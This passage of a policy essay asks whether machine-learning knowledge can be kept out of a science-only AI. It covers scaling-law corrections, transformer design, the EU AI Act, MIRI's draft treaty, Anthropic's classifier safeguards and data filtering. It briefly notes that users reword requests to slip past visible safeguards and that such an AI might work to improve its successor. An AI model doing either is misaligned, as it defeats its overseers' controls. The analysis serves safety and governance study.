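Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had measured the same trade-off in 2020 and concluded that a developer with ten times the computation should make the model 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow equally, by a factor of about 3.2. They attributed much of the difference to the learning rate schedule, which sets how the step size falls during training. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule for all runs, so the step size hadn't finished falling in runs that stopped early, and small amounts of data looked less useful than they were. Later researchers also blamed the small size of the models and the way Kaplan and colleagues had counted parameters.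 The OpenAI team was capable and applied sound statistics to careful measurements, but its recommendation misled the field for two years.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their result by training a model, Chinchilla, with the same amount of computation as an earlier model, Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters to Gopher's 280 billion, but was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens instead of 300 billion. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla answered 67.6% correctly and Gopher 60.0%.

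Their published constants were wrong all the same. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a chart in the paper by reading the position and colour of each dot, and fitted the formula again:

| | E | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2085.43 | 0.3658 |

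The original confidence intervals were so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs. One of the lead authors later confirmed that this happened because the team had averaged the errors instead of adding them, which made the values so small that the optimizer stopped too early.

The correction changes the recommended balance between model size and training data. For a budget of 6×10²³ operations, the original constants give 41 billion parameters and 2.4 trillion tokens, or about 60 tokens per parameter. Besiroglu and colleagues put the original recommendation at approximately 70. The corrected constants give 74 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, or about 18 tokens per parameter. This ratio agrees with the two other methods Hoffmann and colleagues used and with the model they trained.

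Engineers usually skip the constants and remember one rule, about 20 tokens per parameter. With D = 20N, the budget is

6×10²³ = 6 × N × 20N = 120N²

so N is about 71 billion and D about 1.4 trillion. Nothing in the derivation supplies the 20. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls it an empirical calibration anchored on real training runs. It is fairly robust as a measurement: *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that it stays near 20 under three ways of counting the parameters. But it belongs to a particular architecture and kind of text, and researchers who used better data have found a lower ratio. In this respect it is like an activation energy, which a chemist can use in a formula but has to measure first.

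Extrapolation is also less reliable than the formula makes it look. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of scaling measurements and searched for all the curves that fitted them at least as well as the curve found by the standard procedure. At 300 times the largest training budget in the data, the curves' estimates of the computation needed to reach a given loss differed by factors of 14 to 146. Finding out which curve is right requires training a larger model.

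### What developers do with the rule now

Few developers today follow the rule of 20 training tokens per parameter. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues, 2026) covers 257 base models whose reports give both the parameter count and the number of training tokens. In dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, the median was about 6,800 tokens per parameter below 1 billion parameters, 1,040 between 1 and 10 billion, and 210 between 10 and 100 billion. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, had a median of 1,640 tokens per active parameter.

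The reason is that the rule minimizes only the computation used in training. A popular model answers so many questions that running it can take more computation than training it, and small models take less computation to run. By the corrected formula, a model with 28 billion parameters and 5.9 trillion tokens should reach the same loss as the 71-billion-parameter model above. It would take about 1.7 times as much computation to train but 40% as much to run. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) adds that small, heavily trained models have a further advantage when a system makes several attempts at each question. Large models are also now trained on more data than the rule recommends. Llama 3 70B reportedly used 15 trillion tokens, which *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) puts at over ten times the Chinchilla amount.

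Good text is now scarce, so developers often train on the best of it several times. How much each repetition helps is another question that only experiment can answer. For a model with 134 million parameters, Huang and colleagues estimate that four passes over the same text help as much as 3.0 to 3.9 passes over fresh text, depending on how much text there is.

A chemist fitting rate constants has no use for scaling-law figures such as the number of training tokens per parameter. A developer could remove every mention of these figures from a model's training data and leave its knowledge of chemistry intact, which makes scaling laws much easier to separate than maximum likelihood or the adjoint method. The general method of fitting a power law and extrapolating from it would remain in the data, because experimental scientists use it all the time.

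### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all the language models in those measurements are transformers, an architecture that Google researchers introduced in 2017. Its central operation is attention, in which each token collects information from other tokens. The network computes three lists of numbers for every token: a query q, a key k and a value v. The output for token i is a weighted average of the values:

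outputᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼvⱼ,  wᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d) / Σₗ exp(qᵢ·kₗ/√d)

Here qᵢ·kⱼ is the sum of the products of matching entries and d is the length of the lists. If three tokens score 2, 1 and 0 after division by √d, their weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

A statistician would recognize this as kernel smoothing, which Nadaraya and Watson published separately in 1964. To estimate y at a point x, the statistician averages the measured values yⱼ with weights that depend on how close each xⱼ is to x:

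ŷ(x) = Σⱼ K(x, xⱼ)yⱼ / Σⱼ K(x, xⱼ)

With a Gaussian kernel, K falls off as exp(−‖x − xⱼ‖²/(2h²)), where h sets the width. If all the keys have the same length and h² = √d, the Gaussian kernel and attention give identical weights. The important difference is that the statistician takes the positions xⱼ as given, while the transformer learns to compute queries, keys and values from the text.

Most other parts of a transformer also have relatives elsewhere:

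| Part | Nearest general tool | What people learned by trying |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | kernel smoothing | that it can replace reading the text in sequence |
| Division by √d | the variance of a sum of d terms | very little, since the factor follows from the variance |
| Residual connection, which adds a layer's input to its output | Euler's method for differential equations | that very deep networks then become trainable |
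| Normalization | standardizing a variable | that it works better before each layer than after it |
| Position encoding | waves and rotations | which version gives the lowest loss |
| SwiGLU, a gated activation function | nothing very close | the function itself |

When Noam Shazeer tested SwiGLU and several similar functions in 2020, he did not explain why they worked and jokingly credited divine benevolence. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes this approach as typical of the field. Researchers optimize directly for the benchmarks they use to judge progress, so a method can become standard before anyone understands it. A doctor could not work this way, because each trial of a treatment takes years and puts patients at risk.

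The resemblances in the table are easier to see in hindsight. Kernel smoothing had been in textbooks for decades, but nothing in it suggests stacking dozens of smoothers, interleaving them with small networks and training the result to predict the next word. "Attention Is All You Need" (2017) simplified a translation system that already combined attention with a recurrent network, and the system worked better without the recurrence.

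### How much progress this knowledge accounts for

Withholding discoveries like these would achieve little unless they had made much difference. Researchers usually measure that difference by how much less computation a newer method needs to reach the same performance. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, the image network that started the deep learning boom in 2012, fell 44-fold by 2019. For language models, Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that methods became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Whitfill argued in 2025 that this estimate could be about ten times too high, because newer methods also tended to run on bigger computers and the estimate attributed some of the effect of size to the methods.

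Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for the factor of 22,000 by experiment. They undid one improvement at a time in a small modern transformer and measured how much more computation it then needed. Changes of activation function and position encoding had small effects, and common learning rate schedules hardly differed. Normalization and the choice of optimizer mattered more, but each reduced computation by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains, including the gain from switching to the transformer from its predecessor, predicted a total factor of 21.7, but the measured total was 7.9 because the improvements' effects partly overlapped.

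Most of the missing progress seems to depend on size. The transformer's main predecessor was the LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network that reads a text one token at a time. At a modest level of performance the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer, and at a better level 29 times as much. Extending the trend to the budgets of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues arrived at this breakdown:

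| Change | Computation saved |
|---|---|
| From the LSTM to a transformer sized by Kaplan's rule | 352× |
| From Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7× |
| Other improvements | 2.6× |
| Together | about 3,360× |

The first two rows make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000. It is also uncertain, because it is extrapolated from experiments on models with at most 29 million parameters, and a slightly different slope would change it a great deal. An earlier version of the paper put it at 6,930×. The LSTM may also have been tuned less well than it could have been, since few people have tried to scale one up.

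Others give most of the credit to data. Millidge, who had proposed removing machine learning papers from training sets, argued this in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), but also saw signs that real algorithmic changes, including Muon, were starting to contribute more. Patel and Han tested the idea with small models in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026). They compared the gains from newer model recipes, from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, with the gains from newer public text collections. The采collections ranged from one of about 9 billion tokens in 2019 to much larger ones filtered with trained classifiers. Better data accounted for most of the improvement, though Patel and Han call it naive to conclude that the work on models was unimportant. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data and put its contribution at no more than about threefold, an estimate they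 call highly uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* accepts that both data quality and size-dependent changes distort the older estimates, some of which could be off by nearly a factor of ten.

If Gundlach and colleagues are roughly right, most of the value lies in a couple of ideas, namely using a transformer and training it on much more text than seemed necessary in 2020. A filter would have to catch almost every mention of them, since one paragraph in a paper on protein structure could reveal the main point. But these ideas are hard to discover on a small computer, where the transformer's advantage is modest. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) draws a related conclusion about automated research. In the extreme model it considers, a better algorithm brings no benefit until somebody has enough computation to use it.

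### Skill that nobody wrote down

Published methods are only part of what an experienced engineer knows. The best-known case for the importance of the rest is *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), by the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi. They interviewed designers at the American weapons laboratories, who told them that physics and computer simulations did not settle whether a new design would work. Designers also needed judgement, which they acquired over years by working with experienced colleagues and comparing their predictions with test explosions. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if testing stopped and the designers retired without successors, some of the ability to build the weapons could disappear, even if every document survived.

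Part of their evidence was how long other countries took to build a bomb. Soviet spies obtained a description of the American plutonium bomb in 1945, but the first Soviet test came in 1949. Britain had sent scientists to work on the wartime project, but its first test came more than five years after it decided in 1947 to build a bomb. Both countries also had to produce plutonium, so missing skill doesn't account for all of the delay. An experiment at the Livermore laboratory in the 1960s is evidence against their view. Three young physicists with no weapons experience designed a plutonium bomb from public literature, and the laboratory considered the design credible, though nobody built it.

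Machine learning has similar skills, which people tend to learn after a result has misled them once. Gundlach and colleagues found it nearly impossible to train a transformer by plain stochastic gradient descent with batches larger than 128, while another group, which knew the same algorithm, reported that it came close to Adam once they had found the right settings. Hoffmann and colleagues noticed that AdamW overtakes Adam only about 80% of the way through training, so an engineer who compared the two halfway through would pick the worse one.

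Much of this knowledge has since become public, because code has to specify details that an article can leave out, such as the starting weights, the step size at each point in training and the order of the data. According to the opening of Patel and Han's essay, reprinted in OODA Loop's *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, a new open recipe appeared every year from 2019 to 2025, combining that year's publicly known improvements. Someone who runs such a recipe benefits from its authors' judgement without having to acquire it, which was never true of a bomb blueprint. The recipes are less helpful for models much larger than the ones they describe, and they seldom record failed attempts. They also leave out what the leading companies keep secret.

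Publication makes this knowledge easier for a developer of a science-only AI to find and remove. A language model's configuration file doesn't resemble anything in chemistry, and few chemists would need it. The difficult cases are the files that scientists publish with their own networks for predicting protein structures or the forces between atoms, because these contain the same kind of settings and the science depends on them.

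## Where laws, treaty drafts and product rules have drawn the line

The settings file of a protein-structure network belongs to both biology and machine learning, so anyone who wants to withhold machine learning needs a rule for such cases. Similar rules already exist for other purposes. The European Union defined which products its AI law covers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Hubinger worked when he described STEM AI, defined which research its draft treaty would restrict. Anthropic defined which requests a new public model would turn away. All three wanted to leave most ordinary science alone, so their rules show how well the recognition test works in practice.

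### The European Union's definition of an AI system

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act defined AI by technique. Software counted as AI if it produced outputs such as predictions or decisions and its developers had used a technique listed in Annex I. The annex had three entries: machine learning; logic- and knowledge-based approaches; and statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, and search and optimization methods. Read literally, the third entry covered kriging, weather forecasting by 4D-Var and Arrhenius fits in chemistry. Legislators dropped the list before passing the Act in 2024.

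The final text defines an AI system as one that runs on machines, has some autonomy and "infers" from its input how to produce results, such as forecasts, advice, decisions or new material like text and images. Much ordinary software would meet the rest of the definition, so the boundary depends mostly on the word "infers". The Act's preamble explains inference partly by naming techniques again: machine learning, and logic- and knowledge-based approaches, which work from rules and facts that people have encoded.

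The July 2025 text of the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) gives examples of both. Its examples of logic- and knowledge-based approaches end with search and optimization methods, so part of the deleted entry came back under another heading. The guidelines also place several kinds of software outside the definition:

| Outside the definition | The Commission's reason |
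|---|---|
| Systems that speed up or approximate established optimization methods, "such as linear or logistic regression methods" | they don't go beyond basic data processing |
| Machine learning that speeds up a physics simulation, for example by approximating clouds or turbulence | it improves only the computing performance |
| Software for charts, descriptive statistics and hypothesis tests | it doesn't learn, reason or model |
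| A chess program that looks ahead through possible moves | it applies predefined rules without learning from data |
| A forecast that tomorrow's temperature will equal last week's average | a basic statistical rule performs as well |

Most scientists would probably welcome these exclusions, but the reasons for them are inconsistent. The chess program uses minimax, which searches through possible moves on the assumption that the opponent will always make the best reply, and search methods are on the list of AI techniques. The program's not learning from data can't explain its exclusion either, because the Commission counts early medical expert systems as AI, and those use rules that doctors supplied.

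The passage on regression could mean that linear and logistic regression are outside the definition, or only that systems for speeding them up are. Strictly speaking, both are models that people fit with an optimization method, not optimization methods themselves. If the passage does exclude logistic regression, it conflicts with the guidelines' own example of supervised learning, an email filter trained on messages labelled as spam or not spam, because programmers often build such filters with logistic regression. And since a logistic regression is a neural network with one unit, a rule that excludes it but includes deep learning needs a threshold for the number of units.

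The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, raised the problem in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025). It was responding to the February version of the guidelines, but the passages it criticized are the same in the July text. On ICCL's reading, regression is outside the definition only when it is used to make an optimization program run better. The Act lists decisions about who is eligible for essential public benefits as a high-risk use, and an agency could make those decisions with a logistic regression. ICCL argued that the Act covers such a system because it adjusts a model that makes decisions about people. It also pointed out that under the Act's preamble, any one of learning, reasoning or modelling takes a system beyond basic data processing. The Commission concedes that the regression models can infer but still classes them as basic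 data processing.

ICCL also objected to two of the criteria behind the exclusions. One is age. The Commission treats many years of established use as a sign that a system does only basic data processing. ICCL considered this irrelevant, and the history of machine learning supports the objection. Particle physicists, for example, have used neural networks since the 1990s. Under this criterion, a program could stop counting as AI merely because it had been in use for many years, and transformers would eventually meet the criterion too. The Commission calls age only an indication, which makes the problem less serious but doesn't explain why age should count at all.

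The other criterion excludes a system from the definition if a basic statistical learning rule could perform as well, even if the system technically uses machine learning. The Commission gives trivial examples, such as always predicting the historical average of a stock price. But by the wording of the rule, a neural network trained on the same prices is also not an AI system if it does no better than the average. A network with the same code trained on a more predictable series is an AI system, although building it takes the same knowledge.

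The exclusion for physics is the most relevant to a science-only AI. By the Commission's reasoning, the seismologists' neural network that replaces a wave simulator would fall outside the definition because it speeds up an established simulation. That makes sense in a law meant to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, which a faster simulation rarely threatens. But a developer who used the same line to withhold machine learning knowledge would leave in a complete neural network and the instructions for training it.

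The Commission doesn't claim to have settled the doubtful cases. Its guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act with authority. The Commission comes close to conceding that the definition fails the recognition test when it writes that nobody should apply the definition mechanically and that no automatic test or exhaustive list is possible.

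The Act can still work because its duties depend mainly on what a system is for, and few follow from the definition alone. It bans certain practices, regulates high-risk uses and requires transparency in a few others. According to the Commission, the vast majority of AI systems face no requirements. A benefits agency's regression matters because it affects people's benefits, and a court could conclude this without deciding where statistics ends and machine learning begins.

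### Restricted research in a draft treaty

MIRI's draft treaty is meant to stop governments and companies from building AI much smarter than people until somebody knows how to do it safely. Part of it concerns research. *Article VIII* covers improvements to the methods used to create frontier models, which are roughly the most capable models of the day, if the improvements would make models more capable or make AI more efficient to develop or use. It also covers:

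- training methods that spread the work over scattered computers or run on consumer hardware
- AI paradigms other than machine learning
- advances in making AI-relevant chips
- the design of faster or more efficient AI chips

A division of the treaty's agency would classify each restricted activity as either banned or controlled, meaning allowed under monitoring. Governments would have to prevent banned research on their territory and could not fund, publish or teach it.

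The clause on frontier models defines research by its effect and names no techniques. Maximum likelihood, the chain rule and the singular value decomposition are unrestricted until somebody uses them to build better frontier models. Training know-how fits the clause well. For example, a study that finds a better ratio of training data to parameters is useful only for building better models, so there would be little argument about whether to restrict it.

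The clause is harder to apply to the general tools. When Lass and colleagues worked on the Newton–Schulz iteration in 2020, their research would have counted as quantum chemistry. Now that Muon uses the iteration, a chemist who finds a faster version has also found a possible improvement to training, perhaps without knowing that Muon exists. That ignorance would be no defence, because the clause covers research that "would improve" frontier models. An effect can also be unknown when the research is done. Günther Schulz could not have guessed in 1933 that his method for inverting matrices would be used to train AI models.

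The clauses on chips and other AI paradigms define what they cover by subject, and they reach further into ordinary science. Making better chips depends on optics, chemistry and materials science, and factories use many of the same processes for AI chips as for other advanced chips. A science-only AI could therefore violate the chip clause without knowing any machine learning. The clause on paradigms beyond machine learning applies regardless of the effects of the research, and it is unclear from the wording whether a better theorem prover or search method would count.

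The draft treaty leaves doubtful cases to its research division, which would interpret the categories, answer questions from researchers and governments, and change the definitions as circumstances change. The chemist could ask the division before publishing. This is more workable than a fixed list, because the categories of machine learning go out of date quickly. A note to the draft gives the example of AlphaGo, which was among the most advanced AI systems in 2016 but whose development doesn't fit neatly into today's stages of pretraining, post-training and use. The drawback is that researchers can't always tell from the text alone what is allowed. The division would also need staff who know machine learning well enough to predict which results in other fields would help it.

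The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 was an older attempt to restrict knowledge by subject. It made information about nuclear weapons and nuclear energy "born secret", meaning secret from the moment anyone thought of it. Congress replaced the law in 1954 because private companies needed some of the restricted information to develop a civilian nuclear industry. In the terms of the cost test, the secrecy had removed something that harmless users needed. The courts never fully tested the doctrine. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case before it reached the Supreme Court.

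MIRI's proposal also has a rule based on scale, which is much easier to apply than one based on effect or subject. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and require neither for smaller runs. At 20 training tokens per parameter, the formula C = 6ND (operations = 6 × parameters × tokens) puts the lower limit at about 9 billion parameters and 180 billion tokens, and the upper limit at about 91 billion parameters and 1.8 trillion tokens.

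Ordinary model fitting falls far below these limits. Fitting the Arrhenius line to ten measurements in a thousand steps of gradient descent takes roughly 10⁵ operations, about 17 powers of ten below the lower limit. But counting operations can't entirely replace a definition of AI. A supercomputer that performs 10¹⁸ operations a second reaches 10²² in under three hours, so a limit on all computation would catch climate simulations. The proposal therefore counts only AI training, which an inspector would still have to distinguish from other large computations. A big enough 4D-Var run would be hard to classify because it also adjusts many numbers by sending gradients backwards through many steps, and the inspector would have to look at what the numbers are for.

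A fixed limit on training computation also allows more capable models each year, because algorithms and data improve. Scher and colleagues expect that a model trained at the upper limit will be more capable, perhaps much more, by the time any agreement takes effect. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took only about four times the computation that the upper limit allows. Because of this progress, they want to limit research as well as computation. They describe the research limits as narrowly targeted at work that leads towards superintelligence or would undermine the agreement.

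Enforcing limits on research is a separate problem from defining them. Inspectors could interview researchers, rely on whistleblowers or review training code, and analysts can compare these methods without settling exactly what a treaty would prohibit. But an inspector who reads a laboratory's code will eventually need to know whether a faster matrix routine counts as prohibited research.

### Anthropic's limit on "frontier LLM development"

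Anthropic's rule is the only one of these that is used many times a day to separate machine learning questions from other questions. In June 2026 the company released one new model in two forms. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small number of vetted partners, and Claude Fable 5 went to the public with extra safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes these safeguards as classifiers, programs that check each request and step in when they detect certain topics. The topics include cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and what Anthropic calls frontier LLM (large language model) development.

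Its examples are building pretraining pipelines and the infrastructure for training on many machines at once, and designing machine learning accelerators, the chips used for training. These engineering tasks matter mostly at very large scale. None of them concerns the general tools, and Anthropic says the classifiers should not affect the vast majority of AI development or research. It says it worries that Fable 5 could speed up other developers who build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards.

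### The hidden version and its reversal

*Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026), a forum post from the day after the release, reproduces the rule's original wording. When the system detected frontier LLM development, it would make Fable 5 less effective without telling the user. Anthropic might alter the prompt, use a steering vector to push the model's internal activity in a chosen direction, or switch in a small set of retrained weights. The company estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

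*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Nathan Lambert, who develops open models, calling the hidden loss of access appalling. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought it supported the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly. Critics cited in Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* feared that academic researchers could no longer benchmark the model, because a researcher who got a poor answer could not tell whether the model was incapable or the safeguard had weakened it.

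Anthropic apologized and reversed the decision within two days. Flagged requests would now go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user would see a notice. The company's explanation, which appears in Willison (2026), *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, is also relevant to other boundaries. Users can probe a visible safeguard by rewording a request until it gets through, so the classifier has to be robust. A hidden safeguard doesn't show users when a request has been flagged, and Anthropic said it could therefore target the safeguard more narrowly, with very few false positives (harmless requests wrongly flagged). It warned that making the safeguard visible might lead to more false positives.

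So the breadth of the restriction depended partly on how hard people would try to get around it. But users had only Anthropic's word that the hidden version was narrow. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* points out that users can't report false positives they never see, and their complaints had helped make earlier classifiers more accurate.

### Complaints about the border

The same post calls the border between frontier LLM development and other AI research "extremely blurry, if it exists at all". Its author's friends in AI safety could not tell which side their work fell on. Some of them study how training shapes a model's aims, which requires training models with much the same pipelines as anyone else uses. In a comment below the post, one user reported that Fable 5 had handed over to Opus 4.8 while checking possibly incorrect mathematics in a machine learning preprint, a task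 very different from building a pretraining pipeline.

Kyle O'Brien, whose lab Geodesic Research does safety research that needs a lot of computation, reported in more detail that Fable 5 would launch and monitor his team's training runs without trouble. He said the classifier was triggered when the team tried to make its infrastructure much faster, especially when it analysed profiling traces, which are records of how a graphics processor spends its time. This roughly fits the rule's wording, which names training infrastructure as an example, but not its purpose, because the team was doing safety research rather than building a competing product. The classifier works from the request and any attached files, and a profiling trace looks the same whatever the model is for.

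These are two anecdotes, and the people with the most reason to complain are the most likely to post. Some complaints also concerned a different rule. Behnam Neyshabur, who once co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, complained that Fable 5 would fail people who use AI against cancer and Alzheimer's disease. The named LLM tasks don't include training a network to find cancer drugs. But the separate biology safeguards catch much of drug design, and Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* advises against using the model for professional biology research.

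### Later versions and error rates

The current help page for Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, describes a narrow set of tasks. It still lists training infrastructure and accelerator design, and adds writing kernels (small programs that carry out operations such as matrix multiplication on a chip) for certain non-standard chips. Anthropic has also extended the rule to a smaller model, Claude Opus 5.5, but not to Opus 5. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says the classifiers shouldn't affect the vast majority of traditional machine learning work.

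Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, written for programmers, defines the category by purpose, as requests that could help to develop competing AI models, which the company's commercial terms restrict. It acknowledges that harmless machine learning work can trigger the classifier. The ban on competition would be a poor guide on its own, because Anthropic's consumer terms give developing or training any machine learning model as an example of competing. A strict reader could apply that to the chemists who fitted four reaction parameters in Keras. The list of large-scale engineering tasks keeps the rule from covering them.

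By September 2026, Anthropic had reported that frontier LLM development was among the categories with the lowest false positive rates. It was confident enough to charge users for requests that the classifier blocks before any output. But it gave no figure, and when a category is this rare, most flagged requests can be harmless even if the false positive rate is low. Suppose that 300 of every million requests, or 0.03%, concern frontier development. A classifier that catches all 300 and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others will flag about 1,000 harmless requests, so more than three-quarters of the requests it flags will be harmless. To reduce that share to half, it could wrongly flag only about one harmless request in 3,300.

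Outsiders can't tell where the real classifier's boundary lies. In *Fable 5 Considered Harmful*, the critic mkotlikov objected that the 0.03% estimate came from Anthropic's own classifier and its unpublished definition of frontier LLM development. Anthropic also decides the doubtful cases. Users whose requests it blocks can send feedback or rephrase. Organisations doing legitimate security or life sciences work can apply for exemptions, but the help pages describe no such programme for machine learning researchers.

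### Limiting help without removing knowledge

Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5, so it still contains the same knowledge of how to train language models. The classifier only decides which users' requests the model may answer. Anthropic's biology testing also drew on machine learning. In one evaluation, the model had to predict which virus shells would assemble properly, to test whether its knowledge of both fields could beat existing protein language models.

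Anthropic also still uses the knowledge internally. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic was keeping its best model for its own frontier research while denying it to others. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites an estimate by the evaluation organisation METR that AI was making research and development at Anthropic about 1.9 times faster. The arrangement has continued with the newest version. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model, and Mowshowitz says they differ mainly in their biology and cybersecurity safeguards.

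A science-only AI would need a stronger safeguard than a classifier, because there might be no classifier in place if someone stole its weights or if the system itself tried to improve its successor. Without one, only a real lack of machine learning knowledge would help.

### Four tasks under the three rules

Applying the rules to the same cases is the easiest way to see how they differ. The answers below follow from the rules' wording, except where someone has reported what happened.

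| Task | AI system under the EU Act? | Restricted by *Article VIII*? | Flagged by Anthropic's rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding on benefits with a logistic regression | disputed; yes according to ICCL | no | no |
| Speeding up a weather model with a neural network for clouds | no | no | unlikely |
| Finding a faster Newton–Schulz iteration for quantum chemistry | no, it is a method and not a system | possibly, if it would also speed up frontier training | unlikely |
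| Profiling a large training run for safety research | no, unless the profiler is itself an AI system | possibly, if the results would improve frontier training | yes, in O’Brien's experience |

The treaty and Anthropic's rule both classify the regression and the weather model correctly without defining machine learning. One test is whether the work would improve frontier models, and the other is whether it belongs to a few very large engineering projects. They are hard to apply only where science and frontier training use the same thing, such as a matrix routine or a processor trace. The EU's definition has trouble even with a method that statisticians have taught for decades, because it is based on which techniques count as AI.

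A developer may not be able to use the better criteria, because purpose, scale and effect are properties of what people do. A training run has a size and a request usually has an aim, but the Newton–Schulz iteration has neither, and anyone who learns it from a chemistry paper can use it on a matrix of gradients. The closest substitute is to filter documents by their purpose, removing those written to help people build large models and keeping those written to explain electrons or earthquakes. That would remove much of the knowledge of how to train large models but leave the general tools in place.

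The developer would also have no outside body to rule on doubtful cases. A court can wait until a dispute arises, and the treaty's research division could answer a chemist's letter, but someone who prepares training data has to decide on every doubtful document before training begins. Errors in that data also last longer. When Anthropic's classifier makes a mistake, one user gets an answer from a weaker model, whereas a filter that wrongly removes the only clear account of a method in quantum chemistry affects every chemist who uses the system.

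## Removing the subject from a model's training data

Training collections contain hundreds of millions of documents or more, so nobody can pick the ones for a science-only AI by hand. Developers instead use data filtering, in which software removes text on a chosen subject before training. Researchers have tried this on medicine, biology and weapons, and several measured how much the filter damaged the model's knowledge of neighbouring subjects. Their results are the closest thing to evidence on the cost test.

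### Labels, a classifier and a threshold

To filter training data, a developer first defines the forget domain, the subject the model should lack, and the retain domain, the nearby subjects it should keep. Someone labels a sample of text by domain, and a classifier trained on that sample scores the rest. The developer removes all text that scores above a chosen threshold and trains a model from scratch on what is left. The developer then compares this model's test results in both domains with those of a second model trained the same way on unfiltered text.

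Lowering the filter's threshold removes more forget-domain text but also more harmless text. Recall is the share of forget-domain text that the filter removes, and precision is the share of removed text that belongs to the forget domain. The F1 score combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and equals 1 for a perfect filter.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) used medicine as the forget domain, with biology as the closest part of the retain domain. Its definition of medicine, based mostly on the topics of medical exams, includes symptoms, treatments, human physiology and virology, but leaves out epidemiology, psychiatry and non-medical biochemistry.

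Rathi and Radford labelled single tokens using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into features, many of which respond to a recognisable topic. A language model described each feature, and they kept 600 that responded to medicine. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, or if it activated one even weakly and was next to a medical token. The second condition extends the label to a whole phrase such as "insert the catheter", where only the last word is obviously medical.

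Running the autoencoder on the whole collection would have taken too much compute, so they used its labels to train a classifier that needs less. It consists of two small language models, one processing text forwards and the other backwards, with a linear classifier on top that works much like the logistic regression in the dose-response fit. Its F1 score on web pages was 0.894, and a similar classifier for whole documents scored 0.941.

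The document classifier scored higher but was the worse filter. Only about 23% of the documents contained no medical tokens, and about half the tokens in the documents it flagged were harmless. A document filter discards those harmless tokens and keeps any medical tokens in the documents it lets through. A token filter targets only the medical tokens. It either replaces them with a placeholder or leaves them in the input but excludes them from the loss, so the model is not trained to predict them.

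### How well classifiers recognise AI papers

Some of the labels for machine learning already exist, because researchers choose subject categories for the papers they post on arXiv. One category covers machine learning as computer science and another covers it as statistics, and researchers can list a paper under several categories.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, uses these categories to find AI research. CSET's *Creating a Map of Science and Measuring the Role of AI* counts a paper as AI if it has at least one of four labels: artificial intelligence, multiagent systems, or either kind of machine learning. Under this rule, a paper about imaging rock counts as AI if its authors cross-list it under machine learning. A filter that checked only a paper's main category might leave it in the training data, along with whatever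 it explains about training networks.

CSET trained a classifier on these labels to find AI papers published elsewhere. Its F1 scores for the AI-related subjects ranged from 0.59 to 0.86. *An ensemble approach for research article classification* reports better results from combining several methods, including keyword matching and a language model trained on scientific text. The combination found about 97% of the AI articles in Web of Science, a large index of journals, with a precision of 0.92.

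Those figures would probably be worse for a collection of technical papers. Web of Science covers every science, so many of its articles, such as those on medieval trade or beetle anatomy, are easy for a classifier to reject. Papers on Gaussian processes or stochastic approximation are much harder to place. CSET's *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research* gives blurry field boundaries and changing terminology as reasons AI research is hard to find. For example, a classifier trained on papers from 2020 would have been trained on "muon" only as the name of a particle, because the optimizer called Muon came later.

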